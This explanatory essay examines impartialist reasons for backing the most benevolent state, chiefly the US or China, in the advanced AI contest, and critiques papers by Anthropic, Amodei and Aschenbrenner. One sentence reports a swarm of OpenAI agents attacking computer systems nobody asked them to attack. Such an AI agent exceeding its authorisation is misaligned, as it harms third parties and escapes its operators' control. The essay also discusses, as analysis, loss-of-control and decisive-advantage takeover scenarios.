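# Impartial reasons for supporting the most benevolent state's lead in advanced AI

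## Equal concern for all people and the contest to lead in AI

Impartialism is the view that each person's interests count equally at the foundation of morality, whatever their nationality. An impartialist may still have reason to favor one country in the contest to lead in artificial intelligence, because a state that gets far enough ahead may gain a great deal of power over people who live elsewhere, and states differ in what they would do with that power. Someone who cares equally about an engineer in Shenzhen and a nurse in Ohio might hope that one particular state leads because they expect it to use its lead in ways that are better for both of them. Such a person is looking for a benevolent state, meaning one that would use its AI lead for the good of all people, including foreigners, even when nothing forced it to.

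In 2026 the contest is mostly between the United States and China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, describes China as the only other country with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI. Many people want one of the two countries to win out of patriotism. The impartial supporter takes the same side as some of these patriots, but out of equal concern for all people.

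Someone who cares equally about all people can still want a particular state to lead in AI. Suppose two drug companies are racing to patent the same vaccine, and only one of them would sell it cheaply in poor countries. A doctor with no shares in either has good reason to hope the cheaper seller wins, and would switch sides on learning that the other company had the better pricing plan. The AI case is harder because the winner may gain power over the people it is meant to benefit, and because nobody can look up a government's intentions the way they can look up a price.

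### Impartial in what respect, and toward whom

We can say whether someone is impartial only after specifying toward whom and in what respect. The philosopher Bernard Gert proposed that a person is impartial in respect R toward group G exactly when which members of G gain or lose does not affect how the person acts in respect R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), revised in September 2026, gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She is impartial among her children in the care she gives them and among the job candidates, whom she judges on merit, but she is not impartial between her own children and other people's.

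For the impartial supporter of a state, G is all people and R is the weight that each person's interests get. The supporter can consistently be impartial between people without being impartial between governments, just as the doctor is not impartial between the drug companies. One test of this impartiality is whether the supporter would switch sides if good evidence showed that the other government would use an AI lead better for everyone. A supporter who would not switch is probably showing national partiality, which means giving extra weight to one's own country or compatriots because they are one's own.

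Gert's formula is purely formal, so a person can satisfy it without being moral. For example, a serial killer who picks victims for their resemblance to a celebrity may be impartial about their religion. Moral impartiality usually gets its content from some version of a principle from Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, who held it to be self-evident that one individual's good is "of no more importance" than any other's from the point of view of the universe. Sidgwick added a second principle, that a rational being is bound to aim at the good generally and not merely at some part of it.

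One can accept Sidgwick's first principle without accepting the second. Thomas Nagel grants that everyone's good is equally important from the universe's point of view, but asks whether that should dominate our practical reasoning, given that each of us has a life of our own to live. Applied to AI, the first principle helps to rank outcomes, and it may imply that the world would go better with one state ahead. Deciding what anyone should do about that requires something like the second principle. A software engineer who shares Nagel's doubts could agree about which state ought to lead and still deny that this settles where to work. However, the impartial case for supporting a state needs only a weaker version of the second principle, on which the good of people everywhere gives each of us some reason to act, even if other reasons sometimes outweigh it.

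Equal concern also doesn't mean equal treatment. In 1793, William Godwin imagined a fire from which one could save either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid. Godwin would save the archbishop, whose books would benefit thousands of readers, even if the chambermaid were one's own mother. "What magic is there, in the pronoun 'my'", Godwin asked, to overturn the truth? Many people find this repellent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a Kantian would doubt that the chambermaid is being treated as an equal. But the case for supporting the favoured state has the same structure. Fénelon gets priority because of what Fénelon would do for others, and the state gets support because of what it would do for others, with its citizens counting for no more than anyone else.

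Impartialists need not go as far as Godwin. Brad Hooker, a defender of rule consequentialism (the view that the right rules are those whose general adoption would do the most good), argues that a basic impartial principle can select rules that leave considerable room for partiality, such as a rule that parents look after their own children. A rule assigning each government responsibility for its own citizens might pass the same test. Impartialists reject partiality that has no impartial justification. Partialists think that some admirable loyalties, perhaps including loyalty to one's country, don't reduce to any impartial standard. They may have their own grounds for backing a state, but this report is about impartial grounds.

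### Reasons for everyone

An agent-neutral reason applies to everyone alike because, unlike an agent-relative reason, it does not refer to the person who has it. "China is my country" gives a reason, if it gives one at all, only to people whose country is China. "This state's lead would be best for people everywhere" does not refer to anyone in particular, so if it is a reason for anyone, it is a reason for everyone, including citizens of the state that would come second. An American who offers an impartial argument for an American lead therefore has to accept that a Chinese engineer has the same reason to want America ahead, and that both would have reason to want China ahead if China's lead turned out to be better for people everywhere.

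David Hume noticed something similar in the language of blame. A man who calls another his enemy, his rival or his adversary, Hume wrote in 1751, speaks "the language of self-love"; a man who calls another vicious or depraved expects every listener to agree. Discussion of AI policy mixes the two constantly. That China is America's strategic competitor is no reason for a Kenyan to prefer an American lead. That a government would use AI to repress people could be, provided it is true and the alternative is better. (Expecting everyone to agree isn't enough by itself, since a confident aristocrat might expect universal agreement that aristocrats deserve more. Equal concern has to come in as well.)

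Having an agent-neutral reason to want an outcome does not make it permissible to do whatever would produce it. On the simplest consequentialist theories, which judge each act by its results alone, a person should commit one murder if that is the only way to prevent five. Many moral philosophers reject this. They can accept that five murders are worse than one from anybody's point of view, and still hold that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to a better result. So a person might have good impartial reason to hope that a state gets ahead in AI, but no right to help it in certain ways.

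### What it means to lead, and to back a leader

A state has an AI lead when it has more capable AI, or more ability to deploy it, than any rival state. Different states can hold these two advantages. One might have the best model but too few chips to run it widely, while another runs many copies of a slightly worse model. Anthropic divides the contest into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political resilience through the economic upheaval. It ranks intelligence first, but says a country with slightly weaker models could compensate by putting them to use faster. It also objects to the word "race" insofar as it suggests a finish line.

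A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how an ordinary lead might grow into such an advantage, a line of thought it calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, they build better successors faster than human researchers could, and whoever reaches that point first pulls away. The leader then uses its systems to develop military technology, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation or missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. It could then shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force. Some people who expect this hope for a gentler version, in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead and negotiates from strength.

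A leader can pull away in capability even if its rival follows the same path and stays six months behind, because the gap in capability grows as progress speeds up. If capability doubles once a year, a six-month lead means systems about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles once a month, the same lead means systems 64 times as capable. Capability has no agreed unit, so this is only an illustration, but it explains why people who expect AI to speed up its own development care so much about gaps that look trivial today.

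The doctrine also assumes that the rival can't take the leader's work. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, warns that the American lead is close to illusory if China can steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copy algorithmic secrets, or "distil" American models by training its own models on their outputs. Amadori and colleagues describe two camps that doubt the doctrine altogether. One expects humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI, in which case the leading state's good intentions hardly matter. The other expects AI to automate much of human work without letting any one country overpower the rest.

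How much the leading state's benevolence matters depends heavily on which of these views is right. The world can probably live with a fairly selfish leader if an AI lead brings only export revenue and some diplomatic leverage. But if the lead gives a state a decisive strategic advantage, that state's character could determine how everyone else lives for a very long time.

Backing is any act meant to make one state's AI lead more likely or larger, whether by strengthening that state or by holding back its rival. Merely hoping that the state wins does not count. Taking a job in one of its laboratories can be backing, and so can denying chips to its rival. Anthropic recommends several such measures to American policymakers: stopping chip smuggling, closing off Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment, deterring distillation,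 and promoting American AI abroad.

Someone can support an American lead in AI without wanting the United States to develop it as fast as possible. Parrack argues that the country could deliberately run its frontier research below full speed and keep its advantage, partly because the slower pace would give it time to secure its laboratories against espionage.

### The American lead in late 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic said American models were "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones, and called for policies that would extend this lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, since it competes with the Chinese laboratories and wants the export controls, but other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in May that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, lagged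 the American leaders by about eight months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The most recent estimate, in Dan Wang's November essay *America and China* for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, is an American lead of six to nine months.

Some news reports suggest that the American lead is small. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, reported for the Associated Press in September that China appeared to be erasing the lead this year, and quoted the China scholar Samm Sacks, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record.

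A gap of 3 percent and a gap of eight months can both be accurate, because differences in score shrink when the leading models are close to the top of a test, even if the last few points take months to gain. The gap also depends on the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government testing bodies, examined Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. For military and intelligence purposes, results like these are probably more informative than an overall score.

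The American advantage in computing power, or "compute", is much larger. Parrack puts it at about 9 to 1 and regards it as the real lead, amounting to years, compared with a few months for the research lead. Freedom Frequency puts the ratio at roughly 7 to 1. More compute doesn't speed up research proportionally, because research is hard to split into parallel pieces. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Deployment scales more directly with compute, so even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them.

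Ownership figures support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. This is a share of the world total, not a ratio to the United States, and it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

None of this gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage today. China has nuclear weapons and models less than a year behind, and the United States can't dictate terms to it. It is harder to estimate how the gap would respond if American policy changed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post of 1 December on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capability China produces with its own chips, talent and data from the capability it gets from the United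 States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. If much of China's capability comes from the United States, Chinese progress would slow along with American progress, and cutting off those channels could widen the gap even if no American laboratory sped up. If little of it does, a slower America would have to rely much more on its advantage in compute.

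## How equal concern can require taking a side

Most choices help some people more than others, even when the person choosing cares equally about everyone. A judge who enforces a contract makes one party richer and the other poorer. This isn't favouritism, because the judge would have ruled the same way if the parties had changed places.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Brad Hooker's distinction between three levels of impartiality: whether a person applies a rule impartially, whether they use equal concern for everyone as a direct guide to decisions, and whether the content of the rules holds up from an impartial standpoint. An official who grants export licences for AI chips applies the rule impartially if her cousin's company gets the same answer as any other company in its position, even if the rule treats some countries worse than others. She would be using equal concern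 as a direct guide if she put the rulebook aside and asked which decision would be best for everyone in the world. Whether there should be a rule that treats some countries worse is a question about the rule's content.

Applying rules evenly doesn't give anyone a reason to side with one state over another, but the other two levels can. Equal concern as a direct guide to action supports helping whichever party would do the most good. If people use it to choose rules instead, it might support general loyalty to one's own country, or a division of labour in which each government looks after its own citizens. An American might reach the same conclusion in all of these ways, but people from other countries would reach different conclusions depending on which they used.

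### Helping whoever would do the most good

The clearest example of using equal concern directly to decide what to do is Godwin's argument that he should save Archbishop Fénelon from a fire before a chambermaid, even if she were his own mother. In the later edition, which Anarchy Archives reproduces as *Of Justice*, the chambermaid becomes a valet who might be Godwin's brother or father, and Godwin adds that if he were the valet himself, he ought to choose to die. On this view, everyone at the fire has the same reason to want Fénelon saved, including the person left to die.

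Godwin also considers the objection that we owe more to people who have helped us. He answers that a benefactor deserves esteem for having helped a human being, and deserves it equally whether that person was oneself or somebody else. "I and another man cannot both be right in preferring our respective benefactors", he writes, since the same man can't be both better and worse than his neighbour. Similarly, an American and a Chinese citizen can't both be right that their own country's lead would be better for humanity. Both might be reasonable if they have seen different evidence. The two leads might also be equally good, in which case neither citizen has this kind of reason to take a side.

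Godwin grants that he will often have to prefer his benefactor, because we know the people close to us better and he has more complete evidence of that person's worth. But if this leads him to prefer the worse man, his ignorance excuses the mistake without making it correct. Someone who has lived under a government for forty years may likewise have good grounds for confidence in it, but they could in principle show those grounds to a foreigner.

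A direct argument also needs some account of what is good for people. Godwin tied this closely to the growth of truth and wisdom through private judgment and public discussion, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* places him nearer to perfectionism (the view that developing human excellence is what matters) than to utilitarianism. On Godwin's view, a state that made everyone comfortable but stopped them arguing would be a poor candidate for support. A supporter who cared only about comfort might prefer that state to one that allowed argument but left people less comfortable.

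### Loyalty as a good policy

Many people who count everyone equally think we would do a lot of harm by reasoning like Godwin all the time. They prefer indirect consequentialism, on which we judge habits, rules and loyalties by their results and then mostly act on them without recalculating. Henry Sidgwick thought that because most of us can do much good to only a few people, our affections should be similarly limited. R. M. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could work out the best act every time. He thought the rest of us do better with simple principles chosen at a calmer moment. Peter Railton described a "sophisticated" consequentialist who rarely thinks about the general good and behaves much like an ordinary loyal friend, but who would change these habits if different ones would do more good.

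We can say something similar about countries. A state works better if its soldiers, taxpayers and officials don't constantly reconsider whether some other state deserves their help more. Perhaps the world also goes better if most people are loyal to the country they live in.

In *The Limits of National Partiality*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan doubts the claim about results. He argues that people who identify with a profession, a region and a political cause as well as a nation would be less willing to die for any of these groups but also less willing to kill for them, which he thinks would probably be a good trade. He also objects that indirect consequentialism requires "the right acts for the wrong reasons". Parents don't look after their children because this arrangement happens to maximise general happiness, and they would still feel bound to look after them if a better arrangement came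 along.

A policy of loyalty has a simpler problem in the AI contest. Under it, an American helps America and a Chinese citizen helps China, regardless of which state is more benevolent, and a Kenyan has no guidance on which of the two to help. The policy is also justified by ordinary cases, in which mistaken loyalty does limited damage. If an AI lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, Railton's consequentialist would have to ask whether the habit of loyalty still makes sense.

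### Dividing up a general duty

Robert Goodin's *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) starts from duties that everyone has toward everyone. When a swimmer is drowning in front of hundreds of people on a beach, all of them have a duty to help, but if they all jump in, they will get in each other's way and several may drown. Appointing a lifeguard avoids this by turning the general duty into one person's special duty. Hospitals similarly assign each patient a particular doctor, because patients do worse if every doctor divides their time equally among all patients.

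Goodin thinks each government has a special responsibility for its own citizens because this is an efficient way of looking after everybody. He calls this the assigned responsibility model. Under this model, if a state can't protect its people, others should assist or reconstitute it, just as a beach should replace an incompetent lifeguard. Refugees, who have no protector, are the responsibility of all states together. Goodin thinks responsibilities are currently assigned so poorly that giving priority to compatriots is often wrong, and "perhaps ordinarily" so.

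He also points out that states must sometimes treat foreigners better than their own citizens. A government may conscript its citizens but not foreign visitors, and may let a factory's fumes harm people at home but not across the border. When Goodin wrote, American law capped the liability of nuclear operators at $560 million, but if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had spread pollution into Canada, the cap would not have applied to Canadian victims under international law. A state's special responsibility for its own people therefore does not entitle it to harm outsiders on their behalf.

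This model does not easily justify supporting the most benevolent state. It implies that each government, whether American or Chinese, should look after its own citizens, but not which government should be ahead. A supporter might compare powerful AI to a stretch of water with no lifeguard, and the benevolent state to the strongest swimmer. Goodin holds, however, that a lifeguard's special responsibility comes entirely from being appointed. Being a strong swimmer is only a reason for others to appoint you, and nobody has appointed any state to manage AI for the world. The supporter could argue instead that this state would do the most good, but that is Godwin's kind of argument again.

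### A reason that foreigners share

The case for backing the most benevolent state has to rest directly on the claim that the world would go better with that state ahead in advanced AI. If that claim is true, it is true for people everywhere.

McMahan makes the same point while criticising nationalists. Some nationalists justify favouring their compatriots by citing the admirable qualities of their national character. McMahan argues that these qualities are a flimsy basis for favouring anyone if only members of the nation recognise them as admirable. If the qualities are truly worthy, foreigners have the same reason to favour the nation as its own members do. This is awkward for nationalists, who want a reason that is special to them, but the impartial supporter can accept it because they want a reason that people in any country could share.

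They must also accept that citizens of the rival state share it. This sounds outrageous to many people, but most of us agree with it in some cases. As McMahan notes, nobody thinks Einstein was a traitor for helping the United States defeat the Nazis.

People can share this reason without having to do the same things. The American engineer can apply for a job at an American laboratory, while the Kenyan may be able to do very little. The Chinese engineer might risk prison by helping, and equal concern counts that engineer's interests too. The reason is strong if the two states would use a lead very differently and a person's help would make a real difference to who leads. Someone who expects both governments to behave about equally well has almost no reason of this kind, however strongly they feel about the contest.

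### The exchange test

People who look for the most benevolent state tend to find that it is their own. They may be right, but the coincidence should make them suspicious. One way to check is to imagine that China keeps its name, language, territory and people, but its government has all the dispositions you attribute to the American government, together with the courts, press and elections you think keep it honest. The American government gets whatever you attribute to the Chinese one. Would you now want China to lead?

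One test is whether you would switch sides if a rival became the most benevolent state. If not, something other than benevolence is affecting your choice. The test is useful even for people who sincerely promise to switch sides on good evidence, because they might find every piece of evidence inadequate. In the test, the change of character is given, so there is no evidence to dispute.

The exchange has to cover everything that matters impartially. If you favour the United States partly because it is already ahead and you think a close race would be dangerous, you could have an impartial reason not to switch sides unless the two states also exchange positions in the race. It also helps to ask which state you would want to lead before asking what you would do about it. An American might sincerely want the reformed China to lead but stay in San Francisco because no Chinese laboratory would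 hire them.

Many people would probably switch, but with less enthusiasm. The drop in enthusiasm roughly measures their national partiality. It does not show that they are backing the wrong state, since people with mixed motives can still be right.

Passing the test doesn't show that someone is right either. A person with an absurdly flattering view of their own government will pass easily, because they would support the other country if the flattering description applied to it instead. McMahan argues that a culture shapes its members' characters and also teaches them which characters to admire, so their high opinion of themselves is weak evidence that they deserve it. He also describes experiments in which researchers told people that they belonged to a group who overestimate the number of dots on a screen. Even when this was false, people favoured others they thought were in the same group.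 Shared nationality can presumably cause similar favouritism.

A partial remedy is to write down in advance what a government would have to do to change your ranking, and to apply the same list to both governments. Asking people from countries outside the contest would also help, though many of them have their own reasons to prefer one side.

### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined one side of the race to build an atomic bomb because, like people in many countries, he feared a victory by Hitler. In February 1939, while still in Poland, he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He tried to forget the idea because he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. But as he explains in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he feared that German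 scientists would have fewer scruples and that Hitler would win the coming war with such a bomb. After Germany overran Poland, he started experiments in Liverpool. He wanted to deter Hitler from using a bomb by being able to threaten retaliation.

Early in 1944 Joseph Rotblat moved to Los Alamos to work on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb. He remained a Polish citizen while he worked there, according to his biographer, Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*. He was helping the United States and Britain because he feared what Germany would do, and the same reasoning would have favoured Germany if the governments' characters had been reversed. His motives can't have been wholly impersonal, since Germany had occupied Poland, where his wife was trapped.

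The reason depended on a fact about Germany that had already changed. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recounts that the Germans had judged before 1943 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail. The Allies didn't know this. Samuel Goudsmit, who led the mission to investigate the German programme, didn't conclude until November 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Rotblat had suspected as much since he arrived at Los Alamos and saw how much effort the bomb demanded even with American resources, but he had stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut. When he learned that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

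Rotblat had also begun to doubt his own side's purposes. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a memoir he wrote 40 years later, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Hitler, and he felt that this was a betrayal of an ally.

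Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. By his account, the majority were content to let others decide how to use their work. Among those with moral concerns, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some feared for their careers. Others had come to think the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly.

Some of the scientists who stayed may still have been impartial. Ending a war sooner can be a good impartial reason to stay, as long as Japanese lives count as much as American ones. But the scientists needed to make that case afresh, because they had joined out of concern about a German bomb and did not expect Japan to build one.

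Rotblat's story may also be too neat. Brown writes that the circumstances of his departure were "far more complicated than the moralistic account" he later gave, though "no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive*, a short 2013 article in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, reports that papers in his archive are inconsistent with parts of that account. We can therefore learn more from the example about how a reason can lapse than about exactly what Rotblat was thinking.

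For someone deciding whether to back a state in AI, the two facts to watch are the ones that troubled Rotblat, how close the rival is and what the leading state intends. Germany had dropped out of the race for the bomb, but China is still competing in AI, so nobody can treat the American lead as safe for lack of a rival. But an engineer who joined an American laboratory to keep AI in good hands could easily learn, as Rotblat did at dinner with Groves, that the leading state has other aims.

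A person can also change course much more easily than a project can. Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* reports that the Manhattan Project did not slow down even after Hitler's defeat. Rotblat could not take back the work he had already done. Someone who backs a state for a reason that may lapse is strengthening institutions that will probably outlast that reason, and they should weigh this drawback from the outset. Rotblat himself wrote that he could not guarantee he would avoid the same mistake in a similar situation.

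### What people owe their own country

A partialist can object that this reasoning leaves out what people owe their own country. McMahan thinks moral reasons come from both the equal worth of all people and our particular relationships, and that neither source reduces to the other. A nation gives its members a language, a culture, and much of what makes a decent life possible. He argues that they owe it gratitude, even if it is no better than its neighbours, and that they owe fair play to the compatriots who cooperate with them. A Chinese engineer might therefore agree that an American lead would be better for the world but still refuse to help bring it about, because of what they owe to China.

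The strength of this objection depends partly on whether favouring compatriots is more like favouring one's family, which most people approve of, or more like favouring one's race, which most people condemn. Thomas Hurka raises this question in *The justification of national partiality*, and McMahan places national partiality somewhere in between. It also depends on whether partiality is a permission or a duty, the distinction Lange uses to organise *The Ethics of Partiality*, a survey of the debate. If it is only a permission, the Chinese engineer may decline to help the American side but would do nothing wrong by helping, whereas if it is a duty, helping might be wrong.

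The impartial supporter can answer without denying that such duties exist. Even parents may not do just anything for their children. On McMahan's account, partiality has most room when we are handing out benefits, less when we are preventing harm, and least when we would have to cause harm ourselves. A parent may save their own child instead of two strangers, but may not kill a stranger's child for organs that would save two of their own. The limits on favouring compatriots are probably stricter, because the relationship is weaker. So if a government would use an AI lead to oppress people elsewhere, a debt of gratitude to the country would not justify helping it get that lead. (The same limits apply to the impartial supporter, who may not do just anything to help the better state.)

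Gratitude to one's country doesn't have to mean helping it win. McMahan says that someone who thinks their nation is deficient might owe it an effort to improve it. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues that partiality toward co-nationals gives us reasons only in particular contexts or with respect to particular goods. If this is right, a person could have good reason to favour compatriots when funding schools and hospitals, but none when deciding which government should gain power over the rest of the world.

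These replies don't refute the partialist. They work best when the two states would use their leads very differently, because then people outside the relationship have a great deal at stake. If the difference is small or very uncertain, an engineer's ties to their own country could reasonably decide the matter. An American who favours an American lead may never notice whether their reasons are partial or impartial, since both support the same side, but a Chinese engineer who reaches the same conclusion has to choose between the two kinds of reason.

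## The argument, premise by premise

A supporter who has only impartial reasons needs seven premises to get from equal concern for everyone to backing a particular state:

1. Everyone's interests count equally.
2. Who leads in AI will greatly affect everyone.
3. States differ in how well they would use a lead.
4. We can tell which state would use it best.
5. Backing that state makes its lead likelier, at an acceptable cost.
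6. No better option, such as shared control, is available.
7. No moral constraint forbids the backing.

Shared control means that several states jointly govern advanced AI and none can use it to dominate the others. If all seven premises are true, people everywhere have a reason to back the most benevolent state. Premises 1 to 4 support only the hope that this state leads, and premises 5 to 7 are needed to give people a reason to act on that hope.

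### What each premise adds

Equal concern for everyone lets foreigners share the reason for supporting the most benevolent state's lead. Without this premise, an American could still support the same state for America's sake, but would have no reason to offer a Chinese official who stood to lose from its lead.

The strength of the reason to help the better state depends on the claim that AI leadership greatly affects everyone. If that claim is false, the better state's lead might still be slightly better for the world, but the reason to help would be so weak that even a small increase in the risk of war would outweigh it.

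If all states would use a lead equally well, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one of them. There might still be a reason to prefer a wide gap to a close race. Anthropic's *2028* argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing and would make governments reluctant to regulate. But this is a reason to favour whichever state is already ahead, regardless of how benevolent it is, and people often confuse it with the argument from benevolence.

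The difference between states also has to be large. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) separate the claim that racing serves a nation's self-interest from the claim that the nation morally ought to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people.) They argue that, on a cosmopolitan view of morality, a nation ought to race only if its victory would be much better for the world than a rival's victory.

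A supporter doesn't need to be certain which state's lead would be better, but the reason to back one weakens quickly as confidence falls. Suppose a supporter assigns probability p to an American lead being better for everyone than a Chinese one, and the difference in value between the two is D. If backing the United States makes an American lead more likely by δ and a Chinese lead less likely by the same amount, its expected benefit is δ × (2p − 1) × D. That is 0.8δD at 90 percent confidence, 0.2δD at 60 percent, and zero at 50 percent. The formula assumes that backing the wrong state does as much harm as backing the right one does good. If it does more harm, even 60 percent confidence may not be enough to justify support.

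Assessing these premises one at a time is risky because the formula multiplies the stakes (D), the effect of backing (δ) and the supporter's confidence (2p − 1). If each is half what a supporter believes, the benefit is an eighth of what they believe, while the costs stay the same.

Without premise 5, a supporter can hope that the most benevolent state leads but has no reason to act on that hope. For people who can influence who leads, the downsides of acting include making the race more dangerous.

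If there is a better option than backing the state, the state may still be the best single leader, but the supporter should put most of their effort into the better option and keep backing the state as a fallback. A moral constraint on backing the state would probably forbid only some acts. For example, it might be fine to take a job in an American laboratory but wrong to sabotage a Chinese one. The supporter must also ask whether the same reasoning would permit coups and empires.

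The argument requires only that one state would use a lead better than its rivals would, not that any state be benevolent. A government that would treat foreigners fairly badly could still meet this condition if its rivals would treat them worse. But shared control becomes more attractive by comparison as the best candidate looks worse.

### Humanity's interest and the national interest

Anthropic's *2028* relies on most of these premises without listing them. To show that an AI lead matters, Anthropic points out that authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and punishment. AI could do this work instead, which would remove one of the main limits on repression. Anthropic also expects armies to field new AI capabilities within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. With access to it, Firefox's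 developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

Part of the paper appeals to everyone's interests. Anthropic says that if repressive regimes set the frontier of AI, the result will probably be worse "for those regimes' own citizens or anyone else". A Chinese dissident and a Kenyan nurse could both accept that as a reason. But Anthropic states its policy objective in terms of protecting the national security of the United States and other democracies. In its favourable scenario, American AI runs the world economy and Chinese companies compete only in a small group of autocracies. In its unfavourable one, cheap Chinese models and data centres spread through poorer countries. Anthropic reasonably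 worries about the influence this would give Beijing, but a hospital in one of those countries might benefit from the cheap model, and an impartial assessment has to count that benefit.

The paper describes only these two futures and omits one in which several states govern AI together, so Anthropic gives no real argument that shared control is unavailable. It does claim that a large American lead would help with safety talks, but that is a different point.

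Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to the subject in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He argues that AI companies must slow down, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. But he thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if they slow by more.

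Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. He says Chinese projects would run risks of losing control of AI that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Losing control of AI would be bad for people everywhere, including in China, so the first reason appeals to humanity's interest. Military domination of democracies would be bad mainly for the people who live in them, unless we add a claim about how the Chinese government would treat everyone else. Amodei moves between the two kinds of reason, calling a Chinese lead both a danger to "the United States and the world" and a national security risk.

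The claim about losing control is the more impartial of the two, but it is easy to dispute. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei has no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about such risks, and that American companies are plainly not preventing them. Amodei's own main example is an American failure. Anthropic had offered some evidence in May, when it reported that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. This suggests that Chinese laboratories test less or publish less, but not that American ones have the problem under control.

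Under Amodei's rule, the lead is time that can be used for research on making AI safe. He thinks an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the danger. But in Stanford FSI's interview *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra puts the American lead at only six to nine months. He thinks it would be closer to 18 months if Chinese companies stopped distilling American models. Unless China slows down too, any time American companies spend on safety shortens the lead, and they can't take a year or two out of a lead of less than one. This is presumably part of why Amodei wants tighter restrictions on chips and distillation, and eventually coordination with China.

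Leopold Aschenbrenner made a starker version of the argument two years earlier in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrated the effect of a technological gap with the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with better sensors, aircraft and guided weapons destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a state with nuclear weapons.

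Aschenbrenner wrote mostly about national survival, and declared that "the United States must win". His defence of democracy is more impartial. He said he believed in freedom because he did not know what the right values are, and wanted societies that can experiment and correct their mistakes. People in any country could share that reason, which also counts against letting any government, including the American one, gain the power to impose its values on the rest of the world. Aschenbrenner saw the temptation to use such power and hoped that American constitutional traditions would contain it.

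Aschenbrenner's plan for China is harder to justify impartially. Once it was clear that the United States would win, the US would offer its adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted rules on safety and proliferation. This deal might well keep the peace, but it would leave the people of China living under a dictatorship, and Aschenbrenner himself warned that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. An impartial supporter might accept this outcome because the alternatives are worse, but would have to count it as a very great harm.

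### Whether leading in AI matters that much

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, replied to Amodei's essay the next day in *The Race to What?* (2026). He agrees that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues. But he thinks Amodei gets from "China might lead in AI" to "China could dominate democracies" without explaining how. A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyberattack, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in hospitals and schools, and one country need not lead in all of them. In his view, a difference in capability matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. That depends on whether the advantage works outside benchmarks, defeats the other side's countermeasures, can be deployed at scale, and will outlast the next release.

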